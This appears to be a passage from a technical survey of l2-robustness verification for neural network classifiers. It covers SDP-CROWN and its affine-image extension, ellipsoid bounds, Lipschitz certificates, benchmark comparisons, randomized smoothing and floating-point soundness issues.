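SDP-CROWN's offset formula requires a ball around the pre-activations of every hidden layer, but only the input set is a ball. The first weight matrix W stretches it by different amounts in different directions, so the first layer's pre-activations fill an ellipsoid, usually tilted relative to the coordinate axes. The lengths of its semi-axes are ρ times the singular values of W, the factors by which W stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, ‖W‖₂. The ReLUs then flatten parts of the ellipsoid, and the next weight matrix stretches and turns the result.

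### Passing a ball from layer to layer

Suppose a layer's pre-activations lie within distance r of z₀. A ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so the activations lie within r of ReLU(z₀). The next weight matrix W multiplies distances by at most ‖W‖₂, so the next layer's pre-activations lie in a ball with centre W·ReLU(z₀) + b and radius ‖W‖₂r. After k layers, the radius is ρ times the product of k spectral norms.

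The *SDP-CROWN* appendix by Chiu and colleagues gives the ball's centre as the product of the weight matrices and x₀, without the ReLUs. A ball with this centre can exclude pre-activations it should contain. For example, in a network with one neuron per layer, all weights equal to 1, x₀ = −1 and ρ = 0.5, the second pre-activation is always 0, but the ball runs from −1.5 to −0.5.

The product of spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and a tighter bound would give a smaller ball. LipSDP, a semidefinite method, computes a tighter bound by using the fact that a ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1. But *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that LipSDP scales badly to the deep and wide networks used in practice, and that even its faster variants scale much worse than the product of spectral norms.

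Keeping a box next to the ball takes little extra computation. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) describes an earlier training method called BCP, which carries both through the layers. BCP takes the tighter of the two limits for each neuron and computes the worst scores over the intersection of the ball and the box.

### Why this works on networks with small Lipschitz constants

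Chiu and colleagues retrained all nine networks in their 2025 experiments to keep the ball small. They trained each network normally, then trained a new copy from scratch to match its outputs, with a penalty on the copy's spectral norms. The products of the copies' norms were between 0.79 and 5.13. The products range from 325 to 1,132 for the five networks that their 2026 paper took from earlier work, which were trained without such a penalty.

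Two of these networks have the same architecture, a digit classifier with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The product is 1.14 for the retrained network and 1,132 for the other. At the radii used in the experiments, the ball around the ten scores has radius 0.34 for the retrained network and 170 for the other, even though the other network's input ball has half the radius. The penalty also reduces accuracy, as the retrained network classifies 87.5% of unaltered test images correctly and the other 98.5%.

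A small Lipschitz constant keeps the enclosing balls small without making the ellipsoids round. A badly fitting ball then loosens the bounds less. For a ball centred at 0, the offset in SDP-CROWN's formula is proportional to the radius, so a ball 100 times too large makes the offset 100 times too low.

### Axis-aligned ellipsoids

An ellipsoid can fit better than a ball if some neurons vary much more than others. Chiu and colleagues therefore also allow axis-aligned ellipsoids, with one half-length per neuron. Write the layer's pre-activations as z = z₀ + Vu with ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1, where V is the weight matrix with each column multiplied by the half-length of the corresponding input. The rule for the new ellipsoid is:

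1. Compute the length vⱼ of each row of V. This is the exact half-width of neuron j's range over the previous ellipsoid.
2. Divide each row by its length, and let κ be the spectral norm of the resulting matrix.
3. Use the half-lengths κvⱼ.

Dividing each coordinate by vⱼ turns the enclosing ellipsoid into a ball of radius κ and puts the corners of the box at distance √m from its center, where m is the number of neurons. A smaller κ makes the ellipsoid more useful. It fits exactly when all the rows are perpendicular (κ = 1), but when they are all parallel (κ = √m) it contains the whole box and so doesn't tighten the bound the box already gives.

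A layer with m neurons and n inputs can't have perpendicular rows if m > n, and its κ is then at least √(m/n). The first layer of the digit classifier above maps 784 pixels to 3,136 neurons, so its κ is at least 2. The true set also has zero width in at least 2,352 directions.

### A tilted ellipse

Two neurons are enough to make the rule fail. Map the unit disc by W = R·diag(1, 0.1), where R is a rotation by 45°:

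z₁ = (u₁ − 0.1u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ + 0.1u₂)/√2.

The image is a thin ellipse along the diagonal, with half-lengths 1 and 0.1. Each row of W has length 0.711 and κ = 1.407, so both half-lengths of the enclosing ellipse are 0.711 × 1.407 = 1. The enclosing ellipse is therefore the unit disc, which is ten times as wide as the image in the direction perpendicular to the diagonal. No axis-aligned ellipse that encloses the image has a smaller area.

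Intersecting the disc with the box doesn't help. The box has half-width 0.711, so its corners are 1.005 from the centre, and the disc removes only about 0.005% of the box's area. The remaining region has more than six times the area of the true ellipse.

The tilt matters when a later layer compares the two neurons. For the objective ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), the true minimum is −0.141, since the two pre-activations never differ by more than 0.1414. But a linear bound that holds on both the box and the disc must hold at (0, 0.711), where the objective is −0.711, and at (0, −0.711), where it is 0. A weighted average of these two points is (0, 0.141), which lies on the true ellipse. The linear bound is at most −0.426 there, so no choice of slope can prove a higher minimum than that. α-CROWN already reaches −0.426, so adding the disc does not improve the bound.

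The tilted ellipse can't simply be passed on to the next layer, because the ReLU can move points out of it. For example, when the ellipse is centred at (1, 0), it contains the point (0.3, −0.7), which the ReLU maps to (0.3, 0). This is 0.7 to the left of the centre, far outside the thin ellipse. An axis-aligned ellipsoid doesn't have this problem, because the ReLU never moves any coordinate further from the centre's, and a point in such an ellipsoid stays inside when its coordinates move closer to the centre's.

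### Geometric and functional loss

For the tilted ellipse, the linear bound has to hold on a larger set than the true one, which Chiu and colleagues (2026) call geometric loss. The 100-neuron example from the previous section, with every coordinate of the centre equal to −1, has functional loss because the ball is exact but the slope inherited from α-CROWN is not the best one for it.

The two losses help to locate a problem, but they can't be added together. For the tilted ellipse, the minimum of the objective over the box is −0.711, yet α-CROWN proves a lower bound of −0.426, because its final step minimises the linear bound over the input ball and so takes the tilt into account.

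### The affine-image bound

Chiu and colleagues' 2026 method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, addresses both losses. It lets the verifier choose the slope freely, and it keeps three descriptions of a layer's pre-activations: the intervals, the axis-aligned ellipsoid, and the condition that z = Wx + b for some x in the previous layer's ellipsoid. When the input set is an l2 ball, the last condition describes the first layer's pre-activations exactly. In later layers it adds no error, but the previous layer's ellipsoid may already be too large.

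Verifiers that work with boxes have long had the option of using zonotopes, which are images of a hypercube under a matrix. *PaRoT* (2020), a framework for training robust networks, offers zonotopes because affine layers map them without increasing the error, although they require more computation than boxes.

The main theorem generalises the offset formula from the previous section. Let pⱼzⱼ + qⱼ be the upper line of neuron j's ReLU, and let eⱼ be the half-lengths of the axis-aligned ellipsoid. For any slope g, any multipliers λⱼ > 0, τⱼ ≥ 0 and η ≥ 0, and every z that satisfies all three descriptions,

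cᵀReLU(z) ≥ gᵀz + h,

where

h = −Σ τⱼqⱼ − ½[η + σ + Σ(φⱼ²/λⱼ − λⱼz₀ⱼ²)]

and φⱼ = min{cⱼ − gⱼ + τⱼ(1 − pⱼ) − λⱼz₀ⱼ, gⱼ + τⱼpⱼ + λⱼz₀ⱼ, 0}.

The number σ comes from the matrix

M = Vᵀ[diag(λ) − η·diag(e)⁻²]V.

σ must be nonnegative and at least M's largest eigenvalue. The τⱼ account for the intervals, η for the axis-aligned ellipsoid, and M for the affine image. When η = 0, τ = 0, all λⱼ equal λ, and σ = λ‖V‖₂², the formula reduces to the earlier one for a ball of radius ‖V‖₂.

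### A shorter proof, and what it reveals

Chiu and colleagues derive the theorem from the dual of a semidefinite program. The elementary derivation from the previous section also works, with one extra step. Every z in the set equals z₀ + Vu for some u of length at most 1, so

Σλⱼ(zⱼ − z₀ⱼ)² = uᵀMu + ηΣ((zⱼ − z₀ⱼ)/eⱼ)² ≤ σ + η.

This inequality replaces the ball constraint. Adding half of it and τⱼ times each upper line to the objective, then minimising over each coordinate separately, gives the formula for h.

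Besides the intervals, the proof uses only this inequality about z, which describes an axis-aligned ellipsoid with half-lengths √((σ + η)/λⱼ). Each linear bound the method produces therefore holds throughout the part of an axis-aligned ellipsoid that lies inside the box, even though Chiu and colleagues present the method as preserving correlations between neurons. The correlations determine which ellipsoids are allowed. The original method fixes one ellipsoid per layer in advance, while the new one can choose a different ellipsoid for each objective.

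This freedom does not help with the tilted ellipse. Every axis-aligned ellipse around the image contains the points (0, 0.711) and (0, −0.711), so the new method cannot prove a bound higher than −0.426 either. The slope cut that Fazlyab and colleagues introduced for pairs of neurons would give −0.1414, because it directly limits the difference between two activations.

The freedom helps when a few neurons make the ellipsoid too large for all the others. Suppose 101 inputs range over the unit ball. Each of the first 100 inputs feeds one neuron, the last input feeds 25 identical neurons, and the objective is minus the sum of the first 100 activations. The 25 copies make κ = 5, so the original rule puts every neuron in a ball of radius 5.

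| Method | Offset | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | −50 | −55 |
| Original SDP-CROWN | −25 | −30 |
| Affine-image SDP-CROWN | −5 | −10 |
| True minimum | – | −10 |

The affine-image bound is exact because the verifier can choose half-lengths of 5 for the copies, which don't affect the objective, and 1 for everything else.

### Replacing the matrix condition

The scalar σ must satisfy the semidefinite condition σI − M ⪰ 0, where M has one row per input of the layer. Enforcing this exactly would bring back the heavy computation that SDP-CROWN was designed to avoid. The original method in effect uses σ = ‖V‖₂² max λⱼ, which is quick to compute but depends only on the largest multiplier and the most stretched direction.

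The new method uses a theorem of Gershgorin, which says that every eigenvalue of M is at most the largest value of

Mᵢᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} |Mᵢⱼ|

over the rows i. Rescaling the coordinates changes these row sums but not the eigenvalues, so for any positive scaling factors ωᵢ the verifier can take

σ = max over i of max{0, Mᵢᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (ωⱼ/ωᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ|}.

This is the scaled diagonal-dominance test, named for making σI − M diagonally dominant after scaling, which means that each diagonal entry outweighs the other entries in its row combined. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) had already used the test to build layers guaranteed to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

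The tilted ellipse gives a 2×2 matrix to check it on. The objective needs a multiplier only on the second neuron. With λ₂ = 1 and λ₁ close to 0, M has diagonal entries 0.5 and 0.005 and off-diagonal entries 0.05. Its eigenvalues are 0.505 and 0. Without scaling, the row sums are 0.55 and 0.055, so σ = 0.55. With ω₂/ω₁ = 0.1, they become 0.5 + 0.005 and 0.005 + 0.5, so σ = 0.505, which is exact. If the second neuron has slope −½, tuning λ₂ gives an offset of −½√σ:

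| Test | σ | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | 1 | −0.5 |
| Row sums without scaling | 0.55 | −0.371 |
| Row sums with the best scaling | 0.505 | −0.355 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.505 | −0.355 |

The last offset is also the one that α-CROWN gets from the interval alone, as the argument above requires.

The best scaling is exact for every positive semidefinite 2×2 matrix, but not always for larger ones, because the test ignores the signs of the off-diagonal entries. For the 3×3 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −½ everywhere else, the largest eigenvalue is 1.5, but the best bound the test can give is 2.

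The same argument covers other input norms. For an l∞ box, the row values need their own limits, and σ becomes their sum instead of their maximum.

### Convolutions and branch and bound

In a convolutional layer, each neuron depends on only a small window of the image. The entry of M for a pair of inputs can be nonzero only if some window contains both. With 4×4 windows, each pixel can share a window only with pixels in the 7×7 block around it. The digit classifier's first layer has 784 inputs, so M has about 615,000 entries, but at most 38,416 of them are nonzero. The implementation goes through the windows in parallel on a graphics processor and adds up only these terms.

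Chiu and colleagues expect the test to suit convolutions because the nonzero entries of M lie near the diagonal. The test then needs little computation, but it isn't guaranteed to be tight, because a row can still have 48 nonzero off-diagonal entries, and their combined magnitude may exceed that of the diagonal entry.

The rest of the backward pass is unchanged. The verifier tunes the slope, the multipliers and the scaling factors together by gradient steps, so it has several parameters per neuron instead of one per layer.

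Chiu and colleagues keep the branch-and-bound framework of α,β-CROWN and replace only the bound for each case. Each case starts from its parent's tuned values, but the multipliers of the affine image and the scaling factors stay fixed at the values found before any splitting, so the verifier computes the computationally demanding term σ only once. The bound remains valid because every case is a subset of the original ball, although retuning the fixed values for each case might tighten the bound.

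### Which change helps most?

The experiments use less of the method than the theorem allows. On the nine networks with small Lipschitz constants, the new method uses the same propagated ball as the original, so its advantage there comes mainly from the free slope. On the other five, it imposes the affine-image constraint on the first layer only. The experiments therefore don't test whether the constraint would still help in deeper layers, where it starts from an ellipsoid that is already too large. Chiu and colleagues list tighter enclosures that combine information from several layers as future work. The method supports only ReLU networks so far.

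An ablation separates the contributions. Chiu and colleagues averaged the lower bounds on the margin over 20 images and nine wrong classes, at a range of radii. On the networks with large Lipschitz constants, each addition tightened the bound, in this order:

1. α-CROWN
2. the original SDP-CROWN, which changes only the offset
3. the original SDP-CROWN with a free slope
4. the affine image with all scaling factors equal to 1
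5. the affine image with tuned scaling factors

On the networks with small Lipschitz constants, the three versions with a free slope gave almost the same bounds, only slightly better than the original's.

The ablation doesn't test the affine image with the inherited slope, so it can't show how much the affine image would gain on its own, or whether it needs the free slope to be useful. Chiu and colleagues attribute the gain from tuning the scaling factors to lower geometric loss, although they introduce the matrix condition as a matter of functional loss. The shorter proof supports the geometric reading, because a looser test gives a larger σ and therefore a larger ellipsoid on which the linear bound has to hold.

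## How much tightness do these methods gain, and at what cost?

Two studies compare these methods on l2 balls, and both come from the research group that developed SDP-CROWN. In 2025, Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN against bound propagation, branch and bound, linear cuts, Lipschitz bounds, and direct solvers for the triangle and semidefinite relaxations. In November 2026, Chiu and colleagues reran most of these methods alongside affine-image SDP-CROWN and added five networks trained without a limit on the Lipschitz constant. Huan Zhang, a co-author of both studies, also helped develop α-CROWN, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, so the group knows how to run the competing tools, but independent replication would still be valuable.

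### Design of the comparisons

The 2025 study used the first 200 test images from each of two datasets, MNIST (28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes). It tested three MNIST networks and six CIFAR-10 networks, which had between 994 and 65,546 neurons, counting the input pixels. The l2 radius was 1 for the smallest MNIST network, 0.3 for the other two, 8/255 for the largest CIFAR-10 network and 24/255 for the rest. A radius of 24/255 lets an attacker change one colour value by 24 of its 255 levels, or all 3,072 values by about 0.43 levels each. The study used one V100 GPU and limited branch and bound to 300 seconds.

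The 2026 study used these networks and radii again and added five networks from earlier work, two for digits and three for photographs. This time the machine had four RTX 4090 GPUs and the time limit was 150 seconds, so running times from the two years are not comparable.

With 200 images, each image accounts for half a percentage point of verified accuracy. A verified accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about 3.5 points as an estimate for similar images in general. Comparisons between methods are more reliable because all methods are tested on the same images. The accuracy results cover only one radius per network.

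The simplest baseline is the Lipschitz product. It certifies an image if, for every wrong class,

cᵀf(x₀) − ρ‖cᵀW⁽ᴺ⁾‖₂‖W⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾‖₂ ⋯ ‖W⁽¹⁾‖₂ > 0,

where N is the number of layers. The norms need computing only once per network, and after that each image takes a single forward pass.

The table gives verified accuracy and average time per image for four of the networks. The last two columns show networks trained against attacks, with no limit on their Lipschitz constants.

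| Method | Smallest digit network, ρ = 1 (2025) | Largest photograph network, ρ = 8/255 (2025) | CNN-A-Adv, photographs, ρ = 32/255 (2026) | CNN-small ADV, digits, ρ = 0.25 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 1.5%, 1.2 s | 2.5%, 47 s | 0.5%, 2.5 s | 0%, 2.5 s |
| β-CROWN | 36%, 302 s | 5%, 289 s | 12.5%, 122 s | 2.5%, 147 s |
| GCP-CROWN | 41%, 173 s | 6%, 286 s | – | – |
| BICCOS | 38%, 198 s | 6%, 282 s | 13.5%, 123 s | 3.5%, 147 s |
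| Lipschitz product | 29% | 47.5% | 0% | 0% |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5%, 2.5 s | 63.5%, 73 s | 9%, 8 s | 33%, 8 s |
| Full semidefinite solver | 53%, 0.3 h | – | – | – |
| Affine-image SDP-CROWN | – | – | 39.5%, 25 s | 90.5%, 4 s |
| Affine-image with branch and bound | – | – | 49%, 49 s | 96.5%, 7 s |
| PGD upper limit | 54% | 72.5% | 63.5% | 98.5% |

### Gains on networks with small Lipschitz constants

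On the largest photograph network, SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of images, which is 61 percentage points more than α-CROWN and 88% of the share that survived PGD. It took about one and a half times as long as α-CROWN on that network, and between 0.7 and 3.2 times as long across all nine networks.

The Lipschitz product alone achieves much of this gain. It verified 47.5% on the same network, after 1.2 seconds of computation for the whole network. The retraining had penalised the same spectral norms that this baseline multiplies. SDP-CROWN's own contribution is therefore better measured against the Lipschitz product than against α-CROWN. It added 16 percentage points on this network, 6 to 16.5 on the other photograph networks, and only 2.5 to 4 on the digit networks.

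Computing the Lipschitz constant more carefully hardly helped. LipSDP never certified more than two percentage points above the product, and computing its constant took up to 1.9 hours per network. Solving the triangle relaxation exactly was also not worth the time. On CNN-C, one of the photograph networks, it took 0.3 hours per image and verified 24.5%, the same share that α-CROWN verified in 5.8 seconds.

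The order is reversed on the smallest digit network, where all three branching methods verified more images than SDP-CROWN but took between 69 and 121 times as long. This network has only 200 hidden neurons, few enough for case splits to make progress. In the 2026 rerun, letting the verifier choose the slope raised the share of images SDP-CROWN verified from 32.5% to 44%, ahead of BICCOS at 40.5%. This version took 2.1 seconds, compared with 58 for BICCOS. Adding branch and bound raised the share to 49.5%.

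The semidefinite solver's 53% on this network may be too high. In 2026, only 50.5% of images survived PGD, so no sound verifier could certify 53% of the same images at the same radius. The images seem to be the same, because α-CROWN, SDP-CROWN and the Lipschitz product each certified identical shares in both years. If so, PGD found adversarial examples for at least five of the 106 images the solver certified. Numerical tolerance in the solver might explain this, or the solver and the attack may have treated pixel values outside the valid range differently. The solver was probably still the tightest method on this network in 2025, since it had 24 more certificates than GCP-CROWN.

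On all nine networks, the accuracy certified by affine-image SDP-CROWN with branch and bound was within two percentage points of the 2026 PGD limit. On one digit network, the lower bound from the proofs and the upper bound from the attacks were both 84.5%, so that is the network's true robust accuracy on this sample.

### Gains on ordinary networks

The Lipschitz product certified no images on any of the five additional networks. For CNN-A-Adv, whose spectral norms multiply to 632, an image would need a margin of roughly 80 to be certified at a radius of 32/255.

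SDP-CROWN still beat BICCOS on four of these networks, by 1 to 29.5 points, but fell 4.5 points behind on CNN-A-Adv. The balls it passes from layer to layer are too large here, even with the intervals that the 2026 study added back for these networks.

Affine-image SDP-CROWN improved on the best earlier method by 17 to 57.5 points without branching and by 27 to 63.5 points with it. The remaining gap to the PGD limit was 2 points on the adversarially trained digit network and 11 to 14.5 points on the other four.

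The new method's tighter bound took longer on the photograph networks, averaging 21 to 25 seconds compared with 7 to 8 for SDP-CROWN. On the largest network with a small Lipschitz constant, the new method was faster (7.7 seconds compared with 38.5), even though it tunes more parameters. The implementation evidently matters as much as the number of parameters.

### What do cuts add to branching?

β-CROWN adds branching to α-CROWN, and GCP-CROWN and BICCOS add cuts to β-CROWN, so subtracting their results separates the two effects. Averaged over the nine networks in the 2025 study, branching added 11 points, GCP-CROWN's cuts a further 1.2 points and BICCOS's cuts 0.7 points. Over the 14 networks in the 2026 study, branching added 12.6 points and BICCOS's cuts 0.6.

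GCP-CROWN gained most on the two smallest networks, where its cuts added 5 and 3.5 points. It gained at most one point, or two images, on each of the other seven. These figures are weak evidence of what well-chosen linear cuts could achieve, because it is unclear whether the solver's cuts used the ball.

How well branching works depends on the bound it starts from. On the adversarially trained digit network, β-CROWN used almost its entire time limit and raised verified accuracy from 0% to 2.5%. Branching from the affine-image bound raised verified accuracy from 90.5% to 96.5% in an average of 7 seconds. A tight bound certifies most images before any split and settles the remaining cases before splitting produces many more. When the bound is loose, nearly every case stays open, so the verifier runs until the time limit and returns "unknown".

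The average times for branching methods mostly reflect how many images reached the time limit, so a longer limit would raise them. α-CROWN and SDP-CROWN do not branch, so their average times reflect how long the bounds take to compute.

### How do the methods scale?

The table lists what each method adds and the largest network on which the two studies ran it against l2 balls. Network sizes again include the input pixels.

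| Method | Extra values to tune | Main computation | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz product | None | One spectral norm per layer | 65,546 neurons |
| α-CROWN | One slope per unstable neuron | Matrix products on a GPU | 65,546 |
| β-CROWN | One multiplier per split in each case | The same, repeated for each case | 65,546 |
| GCP-CROWN and BICCOS | One more multiplier per cut | The same, plus a CPU solver for some cuts | 65,546 |
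| SDP-CROWN | One more than α-CROWN per layer | The same as α-CROWN, plus a few operations per neuron | 65,546 |
| Affine-image SDP-CROWN | Several per neuron | The same, plus row sums of a matrix | 65,546, or 9,326 with the affine-image constraint |
| Full semidefinite solver | About n² | Roughly n³ operations | 994 |

The affine-image constraint has a smaller figure because the 2026 study imposed it only on the five ordinary networks, so it is unknown how well it scales to larger networks. The semidefinite solver was fast enough only for the smallest network.

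Bound propagation also takes more computation as layers get wider. For two neighbouring dense layers of n neurons each, passing one margin backwards takes about n² multiplications. Computing intervals for all n neurons takes n such passes, or about n³ multiplications. But these are ordinary matrix products, which a GPU runs in parallel. In convolutional layers most weights are zero, so the count is much lower.

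SDP-CROWN's measured running time grew far more slowly than cubically with the number of neurons. The largest photograph network has seven times as many neurons as CNN-A, the retrained network with 9,326 neurons, and SDP-CROWN took six times as long on it. Cubic growth would have made it take about 340 times as long. This comparison is rough because the two networks also differ in depth.

Bound propagation on boxes can handle larger networks than these. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the limit for robustness at more than a million neurons. Both l2 studies use far smaller networks and images no larger than 32 by 32 pixels.

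### When is each method worth using?

At small radii α-CROWN or β-CROWN is enough, because the tighter methods have little looseness left to remove. How small the radius must be depends on the width of the network. At a radius of 24/255, α-CROWN verified 24.5% of photographs on CNN-C, whose convolutional layers have at most 16 filters, and none on CNN-B, which has up to 128.

Slow methods can be worthwhile for networks with a few hundred hidden neurons. At that size, linear cuts with branching and the full semidefinite relaxation both beat the original SDP-CROWN, but they take minutes per image. The case for them is weaker now that the 2026 method has verified more images than BICCOS in a fraction of the time.

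When training has kept the Lipschitz constant small, the Lipschitz product is the obvious first check. SDP-CROWN can then handle the images that fail this check, and branching can handle the few that remain. This sequence would save time the same way the CORE cascade does on boxes.

For an ordinary network at a radius where many neurons are unstable, the affine-image bound with branching is the only method in these studies that came near the PGD limit. It also changes the case for retraining. The two digit networks in this comparison have the same architecture:

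| Training | Correct on unaltered images | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on spectral norms | 87.5% | 84.5% at ρ = 0.3 |
| Training against attacks | 98.5% | 96.5% at ρ = 0.25 |

The second radius is slightly smaller, so the comparison is inexact, but the 12-point difference suggests that making a network easy to certify can lose more accuracy than it gains, now that a better verifier can handle the network trained against attacks.

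### Networks designed for certification

A user who is free to choose the network can instead use a Lipschitz-constrained network or randomized smoothing. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks these as the current leaders against l2 perturbations, ahead of relaxation-based methods.

A Lipschitz-constrained network has a known constant L by construction, usually 1. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting certificate: the answer cannot change within a distance of

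(highest score − second-highest score)/(√2 L).

The factor √2 appears because two scores can move in opposite directions. A change of length t in the vector of scores can reduce the difference between the two by at most √2 t. The certificate needs one forward pass and no solver.

Multiplying layer constants works well when every layer preserves lengths. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build such a network from orthogonal matrices, shifts of image features and an absolute-value activation. Their largest CIFAR-10 model has 512 million parameters and was trained with additional images from a generative model. It classified 92.7% of images correctly and certified 81.7% at a radius of 36/255. The best CIFAR-10 result in the two verification studies was 70.5%, at a radius of only 8/255. The networks differ greatly in size and training, so these figures compare whole systems rather than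 verifiers.

*Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (Singla and Feizi, 2022) reached 67.13% at the same radius, and LipNeXt reaches 73.2% without the additional images. On ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, a LipNeXt model with two billion parameters certified 41.2% at 36/255. A separate model trained for a radius of 1 certified 22.4%.

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class the original classifier predicts most often. If the noise has standard deviation s and the original classifier predicts that class with probability at least p > ½, the standard certificate guarantees that the new classifier's answer doesn't change within a distance of sΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

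The value of p has to be estimated by sampling. If every vote agrees and the user accepts a 0.1% chance of error, the certified radius is 2.46s with 1,000 votes and 3.20s with 10,000. This explains the thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image that Hu and colleagues report.

A verifier proves that a network is robust for one image and one radius, without changing the network. A Lipschitz certificate is also deterministic, but it is useful only if the network has a small, known Lipschitz constant. Smoothing works with almost any network, including ones far too large to verify, but its certificate applies to a vote over noisy copies of the image instead of to the original network, and it has a small chance of being wrong.

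### Rounding errors

The proofs behind verifiers and Lipschitz certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round almost every result. Even the order of additions can change a sum. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Because of this rounding, a verifier can report a slightly positive bound when the exact value is negative.

Careful rounding in the verifier does not fully solve the problem. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish bounds on a network's exact output from bounds on the output that a deployed network computes. They built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations in their environment and exploit it. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Because these networks were designed to deceive, the result matters most to someone who verifies a network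 from an untrusted source.

There is some evidence that verifiers without such a design make errors. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (2026), Tsao and Talbot ran several verifiers on nine problems from the 2025 competition, with attacks switched off. On a CPU, α,β-CROWN reported two networks as safe although other tools found counterexamples. On a GPU, it repeated the error on one and returned "unknown" on the other. In the competition, with attacks switched on and an integer-programming solver, it had answered every problem in this benchmark correctly. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding, but nine problems are too few to rule out other causes, such as a software fault.

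They also show that Gurobi, a leading optimisation solver, can return a point outside the intervals guaranteed to contain the true solution. The discrepancy in their example is about 10⁻¹⁴, which would matter only if the margin were almost exactly zero.

The standard remedy is directed rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. It is slow on CPUs, and PyTorch, the library behind many GPU verifiers, does not let programs choose the rounding direction. Tsao and Talbot's solver uses directed rounding on a GPU and gave no wrong answers, but it solved only two of the nine problems within five minutes.

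Methods that use spectral norms have another weak point. The power method, a common way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below. If a verifier stops it early and uses the uncorrected estimate, the ball for the next layer is slightly too small and may exclude values that the network can reach. Lipschitz-constrained networks have a similar problem, because rounding leaves their matrices only approximately orthogonal.

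Requiring the bound to exceed a small positive threshold would protect against ordinary rounding errors, provided the threshold is larger than the error that can accumulate, but not against a network built to exploit rounding errors.
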